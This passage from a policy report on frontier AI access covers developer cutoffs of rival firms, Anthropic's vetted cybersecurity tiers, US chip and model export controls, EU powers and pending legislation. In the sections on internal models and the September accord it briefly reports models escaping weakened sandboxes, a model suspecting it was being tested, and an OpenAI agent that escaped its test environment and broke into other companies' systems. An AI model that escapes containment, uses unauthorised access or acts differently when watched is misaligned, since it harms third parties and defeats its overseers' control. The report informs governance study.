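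OpenAI, by contrast, let its subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. Developers who disliked Anthropic's rule could therefore switch to OpenAI, which limited the harm the rule could do.

### Cursor before and after SpaceX bought it

In the same week of January 2026, staff at xAI found that Claude no longer worked in Cursor, a coding tool that offered models from several developers. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, wrote in a memo that Cursor had said Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. Cursor kept its own access. Wu predicted that the loss would hurt productivity but push xAI to develop its own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*.

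Anthropic's terms plainly allowed it to block xAI. It is less clear whether Anthropic was protecting Claude from being copied, since the reports describe xAI staff writing code with Claude, not training a model on its answers. Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic bypassed its own customer to block that customer's customer.

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, then bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would remove its models from the tool on November 12. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, citing xAI's past violations and a contract that Twitter had broken after Musk bought it. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided, but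 withheld its future models, including Astra, in the meantime.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still reach OpenAI's models with their own OpenAI keys or through a cloud company. Cursor was therefore in a much stronger position than Windsurf had been.

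Anthropic had blocked xAI's staff in January, but it now promised more compute for Claude in Cursor. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* reports that Cursor was one of Anthropic's biggest customers. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that Anthropic also did so because it valued its access to SpaceX's compute. Cutting off Cursor would have meant a dispute with an important supplier.

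OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting access, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement. The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed, now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). The agreement adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, and OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). If the protections work, OpenAI's concern about copying was real and could be addressed without a cutoff. But better commercial terms could also have changed OpenAI's mind, and nobody outside the two companies can check whether they did.

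### Why outsiders can seldom tell the reason

A developer can have good reasons to refuse a customer, such as abuse, a legal duty, scarce capacity or an attempt to copy the model, but it can also want to weaken a competitor. A legal duty is usually the easiest reason to verify because there is a law or an order to read, as there was when Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026. The evidence for the other reasons is mostly in the developer's records. Publishing abuse logs could expose a customer's confidential data or help others evade the filters, and developers rarely reveal how much spare capacity they have.

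A developer often has several reasons at once for denying a customer access. When compute is scarce, it has to turn some customers away, and a competitor is the obvious choice. Even a real shortage does not explain why this customer lost access rather than another. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which similar customers kept their capacity and whether the developer offered this one a higher price or a smaller allocation. Anthropic's terms let it end a contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

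A developer can also slow a customer's service without ending it. The customer sees late replies or a lower rate limit, but heavy demand could just as well be the cause. Ramzanali and Rajan, who want a law against unjustified discrimination between similar customers, cite a case from the chip market in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had pushed a start-up down the queue in favour of a model developer that was its partner. The commission learned this through an inquiry in which it could order companies to hand over internal information, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

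## Models reserved for vetted users

An ordinary API account takes minutes to open, but it does not give access to everything the newest models can do. Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anyone with a paid account can use Fable, which has filters that block most hacking and biology research. Mythos lacks some of these filters, and Anthropic offers it only to users it has vetted.

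Anthropic splits the model because attackers and defenders need the same skills. A model that can find a security flaw in a hospital's software and show how to break in would help both the hospital's security team and a gang that wants to hold patient records to ransom.

### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It worried that people might use the technology for propaganda, so it released versions of the model in stages and shared it with selected partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes today's vetted programmes as a continuation of that approach.

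Staged release delays full publication of a model, but the developer's control ends with the last stage. Once OpenAI had published the full GPT-2, anyone could download and alter it. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described a more lasting form of control, "structured access". As Toh and Jain summarise it, the developer offers the model only through an interface it controls, so it can still cut off users. With vetted access, the developer also gives different users different versions of that interface.

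### How one model gets several sets of rules

Automated classifiers check whether each request to Fable involves dangerous work. If they flag a request, a less capable model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). The classifiers also catch legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing they blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before.

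According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams whose work the classifiers still block can apply to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers in the cybersecurity programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
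| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It must also attest to its own security, because anyone who stole an approved user's login would get the same access. Red Team applicants need background checks on staff and evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized applicant together, so a European grid operator that wants this tier needs to satisfy both.

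After approval, Anthropic normally records how members use the model so that it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members cannot simply pass their access on to others, and a security firm needs separate approval to use the model on behalf of clients.

Anthropic tested the tiers with another of its models, Opus 5.5, making five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the filters for users outside the programme stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the filters interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none and 34 succeeded.

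ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that the last result, 68%, is almost exactly the model's success rate with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some Red Team activity, such as deploying ransomware. But for the kind of hacking in this test, the filters do almost nothing to restrain an approved red team, so safety depends on whether Anthropic approved the right people and would notice misuse.

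### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

These tiers grew out of Project Glasswing, a much more exclusive arrangement that began in April 2026. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, initially used an early version of Mythos to search their own software for flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many that work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

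In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to security teams that applied (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). At the same time, it merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members to the Specialized tier.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, the free, shared code that many commercial products depend on. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. But the totals come from only 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings differently, so any extrapolation from them is rough.

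OpenAI has its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). By June it offered security professionals both GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access and a specialised model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. On vetted access more generally, RUSI reports that some researchers did not understand what kind of access developers had given them or how freely they could test a model.

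OpenAI has since produced GPT-6 Cyber. In Anthropic's own comparison, it scores 61% on the hacking benchmark, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. But the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of which programme offers defenders the better tool.

### Does a head start help defenders?

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for restricting a model at first so that defenders have time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. This works only if the head start lasts long enough for defenders to make repairs and the people who can make them have access.

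The argument holds well for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers have used successive Claude models on Firefox throughout the year, and Brian Grinstead, one of the engineers, says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. Few organisations are as well placed as Mozilla, which knows its own code and can send an update straight to its users.

Defenders' lead is also short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model of this class, less than three months after judging existing safeguards inadequate for such a release. Fable's filters preserved some of the defenders' advantage, so the release of a comparable model without effective filters will matter more. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.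 RUSI reports that some open-weight models are already approaching the frontier on cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's ordinary models quickly catch up with its restricted ones. In a test of rediscovering 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Mythos 5.2 has since found 89.6%, but the earlier comparison means that vetting sometimes limits access to a model without safeguards more than it limits access to a better model.

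The larger problem is fixing the flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which appears to cover the company's open-source scans but not the partners' 129,000 flaws. By November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Over roughly the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

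VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, goes too far in calling this a staggering failure. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company, about twice the number of recorded fixes. But even if the real number of fixes were ten times the recorded number, fixes would cover less than 6% of the findings.

Checking reports also takes scarce labour. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic has acknowledged that having people check every finding did not scale. Anthropic now offers open-source projects a free scanning service that leaves more of the checking to them. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of its 34 published reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The other six were real but low-severity. More frequent reports like these could burden a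 small volunteer project.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It had already promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, and then launched a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. This change of emphasis is sensible because credits can pay for a model to write patches, but someone who understands the software still has to test and install them.

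### Who is left out

When Glasswing had about 200 members, Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks argued that access for so few "barely moves the needle for the industry", as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports. Anthropic itself said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Selective access also gives some security companies an advantage over others, which is why Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the developers as kingmakers.

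Widening access also increases the risk of misuse. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* relays a warning from a group through which healthcare organisations share threat information. Criminals have abused Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating attacks, since its release in 2012, including against hospitals. A joint effort by Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the tool's owner made real progress against the abuse only in 2023. Anthropic has more control over Mythos because it hosts the model and can close a user's account, but closing the account cannot undo a break-in the user has already planned with the model's help.

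Anthropic shares Mythos's results more widely than the model itself. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security, without joining the verification programme. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. An attacker could still learn from a list of flaws, but Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns.

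### The hospital security team

The hospital team outside the United States is much better off than it was in the spring. It can now apply for Defense Access as an organisation protecting its own systems, and may get an answer in two days. It does not need to show that an attack on it would affect millions of people, and the US government's review applies only to the Specialized tier. Filters interrupted 46 of 50 attempts in one test, but those were full hacking operations, so the result should not worry the team too much. Defense Access permits users to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

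From December 15 the tier requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer allows long-lived API keys. An understaffed hospital may struggle to meet these requirements. Because Anthropic monitors requests, the team should also keep patient records out of them. Approval would not protect the hospital from another government order like the one in June.

Repair is the hardest part. According to a Health-ISAC paper described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, AI is expected to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Hospitals rely heavily on old systems, and suppliers own much of their software. If Mythos finds a flaw in a scanner's software, the team may be able to do little except disconnect the scanner from the network and wait for the manufacturer to fix it. This hospital might benefit more from a manufacturer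 with access to Mythos and enough engineers than from an account of its own.

### Criteria and appeals

RUSI objected in June that developers were setting access tiers without accountability. It asked what published criteria they used and what recourse excluded users had. Anthropic partly answered these questions in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, which listed reasons for refusing an organisation. These included an inability to verify it, a risk that its government could compel it to hand over access, and customers that were mainly military, intelligence or police agencies.

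A later version, which also covers Mythos 5.2, drops that list but specifies in much more detail what evidence each kind of applicant needs. This helps applicants prepare, though meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal.

Developers have reason to keep some discretion, because an impostor could use a complete list of criteria to pass vetting. Applicants could still appeal to a different reviewer who can see the confidential evidence. Toh and Jain go further and propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers. They accept that developers can act faster, but point out that nobody independently verifies their decisions. RUSI also wants industry-wide standards, starting with a common vocabulary and published criteria because formal standards take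 time.

### Access for independent evaluators

Outside evaluators need access to a model both with and without its safeguards, because their job is to find out what the model can do and whether the safeguards work. In Anthropic's hacking test, an evaluator with an ordinary account would have recorded no successes in 50 attempts, even though the model succeeds about two-thirds of the time without filters.

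The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation groups METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Anthropic can also consult its training records, internal transcripts and studies of the model's inner workings, none of which are available to outsiders who can only send prompts.

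RUSI found that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, yet developers and evaluators have no shared definition of "sufficient" access. The EU's AI Act lets its AI Office demand information and test general-purpose models, including through independent experts it appoints, but the accompanying Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. According to RUSI, developers are also reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. RUSI has worked on a matrix that matches levels of access to the security precautions each requires, which would at least give developers and evaluators something specific to negotiate over.

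### Models kept for internal use

Under the most restrictive form of vetted access, only the developer's own staff can use the model. The developer then has no customers to vet but still has to keep the model itself under control.

Vetting customers does not stop a model from getting out of its developer's control, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that containing a model can be difficult. According to Help Net Security, the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed test environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of all the scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, so training can evidently reduce the behaviour.

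Keeping a model internal would stop outside criminals from using it, unless they stole it. Hospitals and other defenders could not use it either, while the developer's staff could still use it to write software and build the next model. Evaluators would be almost the only outsiders able to check the model, and only if the developer let them test something it had no plans to sell.

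## Government control over who may use chips and models

A government can overrule a company's choice of customers, as the US government did when it barred foreigners from two Claude models in June 2026. The United States has more of this power than any other country because its companies design the leading AI chips and develop most of the leading closed models. It can intervene when a company ships chips abroad, when a data centre rents them out, or when a developer releases a model. It has detailed licensing rules for chips, but for models it has relied on voluntary agreements and, once, on an export order issued without warning.

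### Licences to export chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which AI chips companies may send abroad. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to about 45 countries, with some exceptions. They also need one to ship anywhere in the world if the buyer, or the company that ultimately owns it, has its headquarters in China or another restricted country. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying through a German subsidiary.

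When a seller needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may presume approval, presume refusal or judge each case separately, depending on the kind of sale. It presumes approval for most sales to the United Arab Emirates, and some buyers there need no licence at all. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) justifies this treatment by the UAE's military partnership with the United States, and notes that the UAE has also promised to invest in American data centres. Access to chips can therefore depend on an alliance as well as on the buyer's intended use.

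US policy on chip exports to China has changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained excluded, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

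The January rule is also meant to protect American buyers. The seller must show that exports will not reduce supply in the United States, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the product. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers so that it does not rent the chips to anyone who would not have been allowed to buy them.

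These licences have so far put few if any chips in Chinese data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The Commerce Department's approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

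Congress may soon take some of the decisions away from the department. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for China, and an updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Supporters want to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass by the end of 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that in late November a proposed Senate amendment contained an export ban, but the House had passed its version of the bill without one.

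### Checks on customers who rent chips

Export controls were designed for goods that cross borders. A Chinese developer that could not buy restricted chips could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, and the chips would never enter China.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check large customers much as banks do. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to cover frontier development but not ordinary customers. Above it, providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or suspend access at any time, while a chip is harder to recall once sold.

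*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what a cloud provider could learn about its customers' computing. A provider already knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the total compute. It can often distinguish a large training run from inference too, since training keeps many connected chips busy for weeks, while inference rises and falls with users' requests. None of this requires the provider to read the customer's data.

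The provider normally can't see what the work is for. If the university group rents 64 chips for 65 days, the provider can count about 100,000 GPU-hours, but it can't tell from that whether the group is training a model to read medical scans or to write malware. To find out, it would have to inspect code and data that customers expect it to keep confidential. The provider also sees only its own machines, and a customer can divide work among several providers. If a customer resells spare hours, there is another company between the provider and the actual user.

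Under the rule that BIS issued on November 16, 2026, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will give companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The seller must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew it needed a licence.

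At that threshold, the rule covers frontier training but not smaller projects. Over 90 days, 750 chips provide 1.62 million GPU-hours, which a 20,000-chip training cluster would use in less than three and a half days. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading one customer's work across them. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated operators. That would be awkward for training, which needs chips that exchange data quickly, but much easier for inference.

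The rule took effect on November 19. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 (90 days) to get a licence. BIS judges applications case by case and has not yet explained what would persuade it to approve one. The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or posts to users. Legal 500 lists the details of this exemption among the open questions. The details matter because the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, which is what a provider is least able to see.

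BIS has also regulated data centres by controlling access to the chips they need, which gives it leverage over any operator that wants to expand. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to chips, as it can for buying them, when that access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would go further and ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

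### The voluntary order of June 2

The November rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. That rule would have controlled exports of some model weights as well as chips. The Trump administration instead began with a voluntary arrangement for models. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

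The order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, settled on a government review of up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which a developer would ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it, and then work with the government to choose the partners. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners would get access first.

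The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, and it gives nobody rights they could enforce against the government in court.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers might not know in advance whether a model met the secret threshold. It also warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected once most of an industry joins them. Within ten days, the government used a different power, under which compliance was compulsory.

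### The directive of June 12

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9. On June 12, it received a directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government said little in public about its reasons. According to RUSI, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The immediate worry was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department that the two models were vulnerable.

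Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger. The company said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model.

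Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the flaw, and a minor demonstration cannot prove that the same method would fail on something worse. But the company's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a serious objection, because the directive did not cover that model. If the capability was dangerous, removing two of the models that had it would have achieved little. The government may have had better evidence, but it published none that would let outsiders judge.

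Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that this directive met none of those conditions.

### Why a nationality rule stopped everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure it complied.

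An ordinary Claude account does not establish the user's citizenship. A billing address or internet connection may show where the user is, but the user may be a citizen of another country. Export law also treats some access inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. For example, if a company in Texas lets a foreign employee use a controlled technology, the law may treat this as sending the technology to the employee's country.

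Business customers made the problem harder. When the start-up's software calls Claude, the request includes the start-up's key but does not identify the person who typed the question. The start-up would have to check its own users' nationality, and so would any business that built the start-up's product into another service. Anthropic could not have arranged all these checks on a Friday evening, and Greenberg Traurig warned that compliance could also extend to internal tools, contractors and automated agents that send requests without anyone choosing a particular model.

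The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company would have had to block their access to the two models before it could serve even American customers. A permanent nationality rule would require identity checks on individual users throughout the chain. Those checks might be tolerable for a few hundred vetted organisations, but developers could no longer open an ordinary API account in minutes.

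### The return of Claude and the GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget cites reports that there were about 100 of them. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards. The government could approve a short list of known organisations much more easily than Fable's very large number of users.

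Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of this was hardly new, since Anthropic had already been storing Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The clearest additions were the promises to report to the government and work on common standards.

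Lifting the controls did not restore access to both models equally. Quartz reported on July 9 that Mythos 5 was still available only to a narrow group of American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence by then, but a developer can keep its own restrictions after a government lifts legal ones.

OpenAI went through a less severe version of the same process. On June 26, after the government asked it not to begin with a general release, it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners and told the government who they were. While the partners had access, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

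OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted a short delay as the best route to a wider release. Chief executive Sam Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director took part.

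OpenAI's preview did much less harm than Anthropic's shutdown because no customer had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, which is a good argument for testing before release. But accepting the request was less voluntary than it would have been on June 2, because OpenAI was making the decision while its main competitor's best public model was offline by government order. Altman also confirmed that the company was discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI. An administration that clears a company's products and might own part of it would have a conflict of interest.

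### How the EU's powers differ

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or to establish whether the developer has complied if the documents are not enough. The office can ask for access through an API or for the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

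RUSI considers the published legal basis the main difference between the EU and US frameworks. Developers in Europe can read when the AI Office may demand access, whereas the June US order uses a classified threshold. The EU can also compel cooperation, while the US order depends on the developer's consent. An advantage of the US framework is that officials can see a model before other outsiders do. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act do not require every frontier model to pass a test before release.

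The Commission's power to test a model is separate from its power, under Article 93, to require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. In June the US government went directly to restricting users and published no test results. A procedure like the EU's would have given Anthropic more information and a better chance to reply. It would also have taken longer, which is a drawback if criminals already know how to get past a model's safeguards.

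The EU's regulatory powers would not have helped the hospital team on June 12. Articles 91 and 92 allow the AI Office to examine an American model, but they give European customers no right to keep using it. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen demand for alternatives outside US control.

### The accord of September 29

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had shared a draft with the leading developers by July 27, but that no version was public at the end of the month. The GPT-5.6 preview, which took place before the framework was ready, therefore remains the best-documented example of government review in practice.

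An incident in July also exposed a weakness in controls that cover only customers. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models the agent used was an unreleased prototype. An export ban or a customer check would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was using its own model.

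The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, puts more emphasis on such internal risks. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments to monitor models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor will also assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will oversee them.

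The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

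The accord changes little for customers directly. It might reduce the chance of another sudden shutdown if audits find problems before a release. However, it contains no criteria for when the government may restrict a model and gives users no right of appeal. The government also keeps the export powers it used in June.

### Bills that would require approval

Several bills would replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties, but most would not require every developer to get prior approval. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could release a model without prior approval, but the government could intervene afterwards. A revised outline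 published in November would set a minimum federal standard and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down advanced systems, which could include cutting off users. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Neither bill necessarily creates an approval system, because a duty to test does not by itself give officials a veto.

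Two proposals come closer to requiring a licence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the bill, interprets this as requiring permission and warns that the department could nationalise a model it considered too dangerous.

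An approval law could have spared Anthropic's customers the shock in June by settling the dispute before they depended on Fable 5. It could also delay their access to useful models for months if the agency had too few experts or no deadline. How long a review may take, what evidence counts, and whether a developer can appeal matter as much for access as the power to refuse approval.

None of these bills is law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats, with 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, would need 31 more House votes and 11 more Senate votes to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New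 Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier-model safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Restrictions on chip exports have a better chance of passing soon, because House leaders of both parties support adding them to the defence bill.

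## Models anyone can download

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer on a single Friday evening because it controlled access to every copy. Such an order would have far less effect on an open-weight model. The developer could stop distributing the file, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a working model.

### What the weights give a user

The main benefit for a start-up that builds its product on a downloadable model is that it can test the product with one version and keep using that version for years. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, may change or retire it.

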